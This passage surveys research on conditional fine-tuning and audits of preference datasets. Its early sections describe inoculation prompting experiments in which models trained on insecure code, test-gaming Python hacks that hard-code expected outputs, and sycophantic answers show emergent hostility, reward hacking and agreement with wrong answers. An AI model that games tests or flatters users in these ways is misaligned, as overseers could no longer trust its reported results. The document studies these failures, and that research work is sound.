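The Multifaceted Collection contains only responses that are meant to be good. Conditional SFT can also use bad text, as long as the context identifies it as bad. The method is older than chat assistants. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues presented CTRL, a language model trained on text that began with a code for its type. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues marked passages as good or bad according to an automatic score, then asked the trained model for good text.

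In SteerLM (2023), a separate model rated each response for several qualities, such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and the language model learned to reproduce the response given those ratings. Users could then ask for the combination they wanted. This method, called attribute-conditioned SFT, needs no rejected responses because the ratings provide the preference information.

This method needs a rating for every example. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) point out that conditional methods of this kind depend on data labelled as desired or undesired. They propose replacing those labels with a single plain-language description of the fault, which developers can add to every training prompt.

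### Asking for the fault during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The trait then appears less often than after training on the same examples without the instruction. The instruction works as a conditional label because a bad response is a correct response to a request for one.

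A second group, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), published the same method in the same month in *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewrote the answers to school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used Spanish and capitals even on unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the examples instead began with an instruction about capitals, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

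In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model answered in French. Deleting the Spanish half would presumably have had the same effect, so this experiment does not show an advantage over filtering. The first experiment does show an advantage, because every example in it contains both traits and a filter would remove them all.

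Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code may express hostility towards humans in ordinary conversation. The researchers trained models on insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, and unpopular tastes in art and music. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the general misbehaviour. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the instruction.

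### Instructions that have nothing to do with the fault

Any fixed text added during training and removed afterwards might have this effect, since the model could treat the text as a signal to behave differently. Tan and colleagues tested this with the insecure-code data. One instruction that reduced emergent misalignment described the model as writing code that often contains a subtle error. A placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of an error did not reduce it, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

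They also changed what an instruction meant to the model while keeping its words the same. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use capitals when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of these sentences in front. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, although it had no such effect on a model without the earlier training. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The suppression therefore depends at least partly on what the instruction means to the model.

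Wichers and colleagues compared training with and without inoculation prompts in four SFT settings. They also tested whether the instructions that best produced the trait before training were the best at preventing it afterwards. The last column gives the correlation between these two effects.

| Training data | Unwanted trait | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python solutions that hard-code the expected test result | Passing the visible test without solving the problem | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
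| Restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance go with high ratings | Rating by the mention of ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Mathematics questions in which the user's answer is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but abusive Reddit replies | Harassment | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |

Wichers and colleagues also ran the Python experiment on Qwen 2 7B base. Every training solution was a hack, yet two of the four inoculation prompts produced a model that solved more problems correctly than before training. They suggest that the model learned from the hacks how to write Python syntax and follow instructions, without adopting the habit of hacking. Four unrelated instructions, such as one against using C#, worked much worse. So did instructions in the restaurant experiment that blamed food or shoe size instead of ambiance.

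All these comparisons change only the instruction, not the responses, so they are good evidence that a stated condition affects what SFT teaches. Wichers and colleagues averaged their main results over at least five training runs, and over at least ten for the restaurant reviews. Both groups trained only with SFT, so the evidence does not extend to DPO.

### Why the instruction might work

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose the model answers in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. To reach 99%, training must raise the log-odds of Spanish by 9.2 without the instruction, but by only 1.7 with it. If the model initially writes in capitals 1% of the time in both cases, training must raise the log-odds of capitals by 9.2 either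 way. Because contexts share parameters, part of each increase carries over to prompts without the instruction, but the increase for Spanish is much smaller when training includes the instruction.

This would explain why instructions that strongly produce a trait tend to prevent it best. It does not explain the Python result with Qwen 2 base. Some inoculation prompts worked well there, although none made the model hack before training and so none made the hacks less surprising by this measure. With Mixtral, an example of a hack in the prompt also worked well as an inoculation, although it produced no hacking before training.

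Tan and colleagues also raise another explanation, that the model learns to show the trait only when the instruction is present. This alone does not explain why a meaningless string did not work, since the model could learn to show the trait only when that string is present. The two explanations may need to be combined, because a model may connect an instruction with a trait more easily if it already associates the two, even if the association is too weak to change its answers before training.

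### Reported failures

Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In the mathematics experiment, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced agreement with wrong answers, but "respond as if" worked much less well. Most instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, prompts that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only being evil.

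Inoculated traits can also return. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about code security, which they had not used in training, could still bring out general misbehaviour in models inoculated against it. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when asked. The inoculated Qwen 2.5 7B base hacked more often on request than the version trained without inoculation, and it complied with more harmful requests in general. Preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens with longer training.

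Many datasets contain mostly good examples, and asking for a fault that the responses do not show could confuse the model. Wichers and colleagues tested this by adding their prompts to clean data. They found no significant drop in task performance, but the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following precise instructions.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in its experiments on emergent misalignment, inoculation prompts often failed to produce either the narrow fault or the general misbehaviour before training, perhaps because the starting models refused harmful requests. The researchers wrote ten new versions of one prompt and kept the best, which told the model to play a villainous adviser and produced more misbehaviour. If the correlations that Wichers and colleagues found hold here, the prompts that models refuse should also be poor inoculations, so safety training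 could make a model harder to inoculate.

### Hints that may be wrong

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to questions that come with a hint, such as a forum reply or a note from an answer key. It aims to train a model that rejects wrong hints but still benefits from correct ones. The method, SCOPE, starts from questions that a model answers correctly without a hint and incorrectly with a misleading one. It uses the correct response as the chosen one and the response that followed the misleading hint as the rejected one, then presents the same pair in four contexts: no hint, a wrong hint, a correct hint and irrelevant text.

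The researchers trained two models and tested them on 1,000 new questions. The table shows accuracy. The last column covers only the questions that the model answered correctly without a hint, and gives the share of these that it got wrong after a misleading hint.

| Model and training | No hint | Wrong hint | Correct hint | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 35.0% |
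| SFT, four contexts | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 17.4% |
| DPO, wrong hints only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 19.1% |
| DPO, four contexts (SCOPE) | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| SFT, four contexts | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 20.4% |
| DPO, wrong hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| DPO, four contexts (SCOPE) | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

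When the Llama model was trained only on wrong hints, a correct hint lowered its accuracy from 70.9% to 56.4%. The rejected response in its training data always agreed with the hint, so disagreeing with the hint fitted the labels as well as solving the problem did. This is a labelling artefact, even though every label was correct. Including pairs with correct hints removes it, because the chosen response in those pairs agrees with the hint.

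However, the four contexts do not teach a model when to trust a hint. The same response wins in all of them, so a model could fit every label by ignoring the hints. The trained models still benefited from correct hints, which raised accuracy by 3.1 points for Qwen and 8.0 for Llama, compared with 3.6 and 9.0 before training. SCOPE therefore seems to have preserved the models' existing use of correct hints while reducing the harm from wrong ones.

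SFT on the chosen responses in the same four contexts protected against wrong hints almost as well as SCOPE did, and a warning in the prompt reduced the losses to 18.3% and 21.6% without any training. SCOPE did better in the other columns, especially for Llama, where SFT lowered accuracy both without a hint and with a correct one. The choice of questions makes each figure uncertain by about 1 to 2 points. Sun and colleagues trained each version only once, so variation between training runs could add to that.

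The SCOPE experiments did not include a model trained only on the pairs without hints, which would have been the same labels with the context removed. Removing only those pairs from the Qwen data raised the share of lost answers from 16.3% to 17.0%, but that does not show what those pairs would achieve alone. The benefit also did not extend to every kind of misleading context. On a separate test of whether a model repeats a user's mistaken belief, Qwen did so 18.0% of the time both before and after SCOPE, and Llama's rate fell from 14.3% to 14.0%.

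### Disclosures that depend on the situation

Whether an assistant should mention someone's illness in an email depends on who will read it and why. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments of such disclosures by AI agents, models that can search files or send messages for a user. Language models invented the scenarios and wrote two final actions for each. People marked whether each action leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task needed. They also chose the better action and explained why. The dataset has 1,350 pairs and 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

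Two annotators agreed on the preferred action 78.1% of the time. Annotators read a short story about the situation but, unlike the trained model, did not see the agent's full record of searches and memories. They therefore often judged what an action omitted by comparing it with the other action, and could easily miss a fact that both left out.

Tamber and colleagues trained small models with reinforcement learning, not SFT or DPO, and compared three sources of reward. The first checked the text for listed words that it should or should not contain. The second was a reward model trained on the human preferences and leak labels. The third was a language model with no further training, which read people's annotations of the two original actions before comparing new ones for the same scenario. The table shows how often the trained models avoided both leaks and omissions.

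| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.9% | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Word lists | 24.1% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
| Trained reward model | 25.8% | 18.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that reads the annotations | 27.3% | 28.1% | 32.6% |

The judge given the annotations produced the best result for all three models. For Nemotron, training with the reward model reduced leaks slightly more (27.8% against 28.6%) but gave a higher omission rate (62.4% against 51.2%). The reward model was trained on leak labels but not omission labels, while the judge was given both, along with the written explanations. The judge may therefore have done better because its annotations contained more information, not because they were specific to the scenario. The judges in the final evaluation were also given human annotations, which may have favoured the model trained with the most similar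 reward.

PrivacyAlign does not compare these labels with the same labels without the situation. It also has only one pair per scenario, so people never judged the same disclosure in two situations. A model could score better by learning that some kinds of information are usually private, without learning how the recipient changes the answer. To test whether it has learned this, researchers could change only the recipient of a message and check whether the model's decision to disclose changes when people's judgments do.

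## Audits of existing preference datasets

The RPR datasets and the Multifaceted Collection record the context of each preference because their builders wanted to study it. Most public preference datasets come from projects with other aims, such as ranking chatbots or training a particular model. These datasets seldom include the reason a response was preferred, so researchers have to infer it from the prompts, responses and labels.

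### The labels in five DPO datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public datasets that developers often use for DPO.

| Dataset | Size | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Mostly GPT-4o's ratings of many models' responses |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | Pairs from other datasets whose chosen responses scored highly |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4's ratings of responses from 17 models |
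| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Human ratings |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Working code over the same code with bugs added |

TuluDPO is the original Tülu 3 preference data, and the ORPO dataset shares its name with a training method. Djuhera and colleagues made the HelpSteer2 pairs themselves from the mean ratings. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses in a pair the same score, which makes the pair's preference label arbitrary.

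In the code dataset, the chosen programs contain explanatory comments, while the rejected ones contain unflagged bugs. In some pairs, the programs do the same thing and differ only in their comments. A model can therefore fit many of the labels by looking for comments.

Djuhera and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label each prompt by topic, difficulty and clarity. A reward model called FsfairX then scored both responses in every pair.

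### Where a reward model disagrees with the labels

In four of the datasets, FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement with the labels was higher for code, though the comments may have helped. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that even the better datasets have 20–30% of pairs in the wrong order.

That conclusion treats the reward model as correct whenever it disagrees with a label. Suppose that the labels are right with probability p, that the reward model is right with probability q, and that their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

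pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The agreement rate alone can't show how many labels are wrong. Agreement of 75% could mean that every label is right and the reward model is right 75% of the time, or that both are right about 85% of the time. Djuhera and colleagues note that UltraFeedback's developers reported human agreement of only 59–68%, so many of its pairs may have no clear winner.

FsfairX is also not independent of the data, because its developers trained it on UltraFeedback, among other datasets, and TuluDPO includes material from UltraFeedback. As a check, Djuhera and colleagues scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, Skywork, and found a similar distribution of score gaps. But two reward models can produce similar distributions even if they disagree with different labels in the dataset.

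Llama rated more than 75% of the prompts in each of four datasets as good or excellent, but it rated 35% of those in HelpSteer2 as average or worse. Chosen responses to better prompts generally had higher reward scores, which Djuhera and colleagues take as evidence that badly written prompts weaken preference training. But a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores for different prompts aren't necessarily comparable. Rejected responses' scores also rose with prompt quality, so FsfairX may give higher scores to any response to a clear prompt.

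### Identical training on each dataset

Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with DPO on each dataset, after SFT on the same data, and kept the settings the same throughout. They then repeated the training without the pairs in which FsfairX scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The table shows average scores over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

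| DPO data | Llama, all pairs | Llama, filtered | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | – | 56.6 | – |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

The runs used identical settings, but the amount of training varied with dataset size. Each run made one pass through its dataset in batches of 128, which is about 2,100 updates for TuluDPO and about 80 for HelpSteer2. The ranking therefore compares the datasets as released, and HelpSteer2 might do much better in a comparison using equal numbers of pairs. Size does not fully explain the ranking, since ORPO did slightly better than the larger UltraFeedback.

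The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9 to 70.7, so the training did more than teach the model to favor code with comments. The same training lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1.

Filtering improved the average in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. No control removed the same number of pairs at random, but removing data seems unlikely to help by itself. The removed pairs probably included wrong labels, near-ties and preferences that FsfairX does not share, and the averages don't show how much removing each kind helped.

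Selecting pairs by the size of the score gap worked less well. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, keeping the pairs on which FsfairX agreed with the label raised the two models' averages by 0.7 and 0.4 points. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest gaps lowered the averages by 1.1 and 0.7 points. This fits the earlier finding that a wider gap stops helping beyond some point, although the gap filter also left less data.

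### A smaller, curated mixture

Djuhera and colleagues used their annotations to build UltraMix. From each dataset they kept pairs whose prompt was good and not very easy, and whose chosen response FsfairX scored above the rejected one. They then dropped the pairs whose chosen responses scored lowest, set a much stricter threshold for code, and removed duplicate prompts. This left 170,000 pairs. After seeing weak results on coding and instruction-following, they added pairs for mathematics, code, information requests and reasoning.

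The final version has 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from TuluDPO, and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. Training on it raised Llama's average to 56.0 and Qwen's to 62.1, about 2 and 2.5 points higher than training on TuluDPO. Six other models scored 1.1 to 1.9 points higher with it than with TuluDPO. Training Llama took 8 hours instead of 11.

TuluDPO with the FsfairX filter is a stronger baseline. At 70–80% agreement, it would have 190,000 to 220,000 pairs, roughly as many as UltraMix. It scored 54.9 for Llama and 60.5 for Qwen. The first version of UltraMix was no better, scoring 54.2 and 60.5. The final version beat filtered TuluDPO by 1.1 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen, so a simple filter on one dataset gives nearly half of the gain for Llama and over a third for Qwen.

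The rest of the gain is hard to explain. Djuhera and colleagues credit the last improvement of 0.7 and 0.4 points to 3,000 added pairs for information requests and reasoning. But the shares they report for each source imply that this step added about 12,000 pairs from TuluDPO and removed about 9,000 from UltraFeedback. They also adjusted the mixture after seeing scores on the same benchmarks they used to evaluate it.

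Task balance matters. When the combined datasets were filtered with FsfairX alone, the averages were 51.7 and 57.8, below those for unfiltered TuluDPO. Llama scored 13.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 22.7 with TuluDPO.

The same reward model, FsfairX, was used both to audit the data and to filter it. The gains on the 14 benchmarks are not circular, because FsfairX does not score any of them. But the benchmarks mostly test knowledge and skills, so they would not reveal whether the filter had removed legitimate minority preferences. If the filter were applied to the RPR data without the contexts, it would discard about half the pairs and keep the half that matched the model's defaults.

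### Discovering what predicts the labels

An overall agreement rate does not show what annotators prefer. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for specific features that predict the labels, without choosing the features in advance.

The researchers first convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this difference from 32 possible features, of which four are active in an average pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature, for example as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the description matches its activity.

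Finally, they estimate each feature's effect with a logistic regression:

P(A wins) = σ( a + b·z + c·ℓ )

Here z is the strength of the feature in A relative to B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are learned in training. Including ℓ prevents a feature from looking important only because it tends to occur in longer responses. Each regression includes only one feature, so two features that often occur together can both appear to matter.

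Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a predictor rates a response that won as more likely to win than one that lost. The features averaged 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned reward model and 0.5 for guessing. Including the prompt in the embeddings did not improve prediction, so these predictors were close to a response-only baseline. A response often reveals what the user asked, so this result does not show that annotators ignored the prompt.

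Some annotators had explained their choices in writing. A language model matched 60% of these explanations to at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that prompts language models to derive principles from the labels.

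### Preferences that a dataset can measure

The features also describe coverage, meaning the differences between responses on which annotators could express a preference. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels can't be used to tell whether people like formality.

How the responses in a preference dataset differ depends on how they were generated. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled responses from 21 models, and these differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in substance, such as whether they discussed social justice. Dataset builders can check how responses differ before paying for any labels.

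### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Movva and colleagues compared datasets by sampling 10,000 response pairs from each and having GPT-5 mini judge which response in a pair showed more of a given feature. Several features were preferred in some datasets and dispreferred in others.

| Feature | Helps a response win | Makes it lose |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
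| Informal tone | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| Criticism and emphasis on harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

The datasets also conflict on safety. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers a response's win rate by 14 percentage points, whereas on Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowers it by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset.

Developers often combine such datasets. If they discard the source of each pair, they pool labels that may reflect different standards. For example, a joke may be welcome in a forum thread but not from an assistant giving medical advice. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts, so a model may be able to infer which standard applies, as with the two parts of HH-RLHF.

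### Reversing the labels on harmful pairs

Movva and colleagues found many Chatbot Arena pairs in which the voter chose unsafe content over a correct refusal of a toxic request. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs that showed this pattern most strongly, then trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B.

Reversing 1,000 labels raised the reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on other skills, including mathematics and instruction-following, did not change significantly. The text of the pairs stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that a small group of labels had caused the model to score unsafe responses higher than safe ones. The model trained with the reversed labels still failed more than half of the safety items. Movva and colleagues did not use it to train a chatbot, so the effect on generated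 answers is unknown.

Many of these voters probably did prefer the response they chose, so reversing their labels replaces their preference with the researchers' judgment about safety. That may be the right decision for an assistant, but it is a decision about what to train for, and an audit can't settle it. Reversing the labels also affects Chatbot Arena's rankings, moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50 rating points.

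### What a predictive feature can mean

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features are correlational. A feature may predict the labels because people care about it, because it occurs alongside something they care about, or because it is a proxy for context missing from the data. A reward model can learn the feature in all three cases.

Refusals on Chatbot Arena look like the first case. Voters preferred sexual content even when neither response refused, so a general dislike of refusals does not fully explain their choices.

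In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than others. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. That probably explains the low win rate better than indifference to the environment does, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

Suppose sustainability is relevant to 10% of prompts, and the response favouring it wins 70% of comparisons on those prompts but only 25% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 29.5%. An audit based on this rate would report a strong dislike of sustainability, even though people usually prefer it when it is relevant. A reward model that learned only the average would penalise it even when a user asked how to reduce household emissions.

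HH-RLHF could similarly teach a model to sound confident when it should not, since its annotators marked down expressions of uncertainty. They may have done so because the responses with those expressions left answerable questions unanswered. Reading pairs can suggest such explanations, but testing them requires changing one feature of a response and keeping the rest the same.

### Why annotators disagree

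A feature's average effect can also hide differences between annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which most users of the data see only as averages or majority votes. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a strong preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

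The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three authors then classified 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The table shows the main causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
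| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a server, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings, and a clearer prompt would probably have settled which response was better. However, clarifying the prompt would not settle which of two parodies of "Jabberwocky" is better.

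Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, and that more than 75% of it is influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Their classification is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The last row covers errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, and no category covers annotators who clicked without reading. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a reasonable cause of disagreement will usually find one.

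Careless mistakes could also produce frequent disagreement. If everyone prefers response A, but each of four annotators independently picks B by mistake 10% of the time, they will disagree on 34% of pairs, not far below the 39% in MultiPref. But only 5% of pairs would split two against two, so the pattern of votes is more informative than the number of disputed pairs.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise if it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, and signal if the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The two can be hard to separate. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), causes of disagreement can interact, as when different groups consistently read the same ambiguous text differently. That paper also distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

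Consistent choices can distinguish an annotator with a particular taste from one who clicks at random. Movva and colleagues tested for such consistency in Community Alignment, which records which annotator made each choice, by letting each feature's effect vary from person to person. Preferences between paragraphs and bulleted lists varied most, by nearly twice as much as those for any other feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

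Learning this one preference from 16 of an annotator's conversations raised the AUC of predictions for that person's other conversations by about 1%. The gain is small but statistically significant. It is better evidence of a real difference in taste than a plausible explanation of a single disputed pair would be.

### How reward models score disputed pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when people are divided between them. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how strongly each favoured its higher-scored response. For HelpSteer2, a regression model trained on averaged ratings gave mean score gaps of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged, and 0.86 when most called it a tie. When annotators had strong preferences on both sides, the gap was 1.34, which is larger than the gap for diverging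 pairs in general.

Ties caused similar overconfidence in Skywork, a larger reward model. On MultiPref, it gave the higher-scoring response an average 84% chance of winning when annotators agreed and 76% when most of them judged the pair a tie.

To check whether majority voting was the cause, Zhang and colleagues also trained on every annotator's label. For a Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref, this lowered the average predicted chance from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. Both drops correspond to roughly halving the score gap. The model became less confident in general, but hardly better at recognising which pairs people disagree on.

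Zhang and colleagues used all the labels to train reward models that predict a distribution of scores. These models had an AUC 0.16 higher than standard reward models for telling diverging pairs from agreed ones.

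## Controls that separate real effects from labelling artefacts

An audit can find that a feature predicts the labels without showing that people want it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to intervene. They can hide part of the data from a model, change one feature of a response, or retrain after altering the labels or contexts.

### Predicting labels without the prompt

A response-only baseline predicts the labels from the two responses in each pair, without the prompt or the context. If it does nearly as well as a full reward model, the full model's accuracy is not evidence that it uses the prompt.

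Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, came close to running this test on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, then deleted more and more of each conversation from the beginning. Accuracy fell from 72.0% with the full conversation to 68.5% with a tenth of it and 61.8% with 3%. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the response. However, the deletions left the end of the conversation in place, where they also found much of the information needed to judge a response. The 3% result is stronger evidence, because the model kept over half of its advantage over guessing with so little context. A proper baseline still needs its own training run, because a model trained without the conversations might learn to get even more from the responses.

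A baseline can score well even when the labels are sound, because an answer full of errors is a poor answer to almost any question. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that cutting each response to 40% or 50% of its tokens made little difference to the trained reward models' RewardBench scores. The models may rely on a superficial cue in the opening lines, but good answers may also be better from the start.

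A dataset can still contain artefacts when a partial-input baseline performs poorly on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this on a task where a model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other. The researchers added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together revealed the label but neither did alone. A baseline that saw only one sentence could not detect this shortcut, though a model that saw both could exploit it. Similarly, a response-only baseline would miss the possible shortcut in the RPR data, matching words between the criterion and the response, because it does not see the criterion.

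### Prompt-free reward

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain why Bradley-Terry training can succeed while ignoring the prompt. The loss depends only on the score gap within each pair, and in most datasets each response appears in only one pair. A model can therefore widen all the gaps with a score that depends on the response alone. Such a score conflicts with the data only if the same two responses also appear under a prompt that reverses the preference.

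When the prompts in the training data of QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, were replaced with other prompts from the same data, the model's score gaps stayed centred near their original values.

*Poolwise* (2026) can be consistent with this result, although the two seem to conflict. It compares a response's score under its own prompt with its scores under prompts from other examples. Against random prompts, the response scores highest under its own prompt 94% to 97% of the time, where chance is about 20%. But suppose two responses score 4 and 2 under their own prompt, and −3 and −5 under a random one. Both scores drop sharply, so they clearly depend on the prompt, but the gap between them, which decides the preference, is still 2.

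Mao and colleagues split the score into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

For a given pair, let Δ(x) be the model's score gap under prompt x. The prompt-free part of the gap is the number d for which

E { σ( Δ(x) − d ) } = 1/2

where the average runs over prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have produced these two responses. After one subtracts d, the rest of the gap favours neither response on average. The left side falls steadily as d rises, so a simple search finds d without training another model.

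Suppose three prompts are equally likely and the gaps under them are 3, 1 and −1. Then d is 1, and the prompt-related parts are 2, 0 and −2. One extreme gap has limited influence on d because σ flattens out for large inputs. If the gaps are 10, 0 and 0, their mean is 3.3 but d is only 1.1.

When labels depend on context, the split shows whether a model uses that context. Suppose people judge a pair of responses in two equally likely contexts. If a model's gaps are 2.2 and −2.2, the prompt-free part, d, is 0, so its whole preference depends on the context. If a model ignores the context, its gap is the same in both, and d equals that gap. The measure is harder to interpret when a response reveals its prompt. An essay on pineapple pizza almost certainly answers a request for one, so nearly all the weight falls on the original prompt, and nearly the whole gap counts as prompt-free even if the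 model used the prompt.

### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use d to decide which pairs to train on at each step. They train on pairs in which the prompt-free part does little to favour the chosen response, and postpone the others. They tested this on two altered versions of SHP, a public dataset, with a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench over three runs.

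| Training data | Ordinary training | Prioritised training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer in 80% of pairs | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Original pairs plus pairs with reversed labels | 46.4% | 51.6% |

The second dataset adds conditional pairs. The researchers copied half of the original pairs, reversed the labels, and added an instruction to each copied prompt to be as long or as short as possible, whichever made the reversed label correct. A model that applied the instruction only where it appeared would have done no worse than one trained on the original data alone. But with ordinary training on this mixture, the model scored below the 52.0% reached with the original data, and it came to favour responses that people had originally rejected.

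Mao and colleagues explain that length alone can predict the labels in the added pairs. This holds only to the extent that people originally preferred one length, because otherwise the model must also read whether the instruction asks for a long or short response. All these scores are close to the 50% that guessing would give, so a larger model might do better with the same data. Still, the experiment is a warning that adding conditional labels does not guarantee that a model will learn the condition.

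The method also improved reward models trained on ordinary data, in this case 300,000 pairs from a mixture of public datasets. It raised RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82% for a model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral 7B.

### Scoring the fit to the prompt

Another approach measures directly how well a response fits its prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, do this by trying to reconstruct the prompt from the response. Their method, CARP, uses a decoder trained on 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Responses to one prompt usually share its subject but differ in habits such as length and flattery, so the decoder learns to use the subject. The score is

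s(x, y) = ‖ D(y) − e(x) ‖²

where e(x) is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and D(y) is the decoder's attempt to recover it from the response. A lower score means a better fit.

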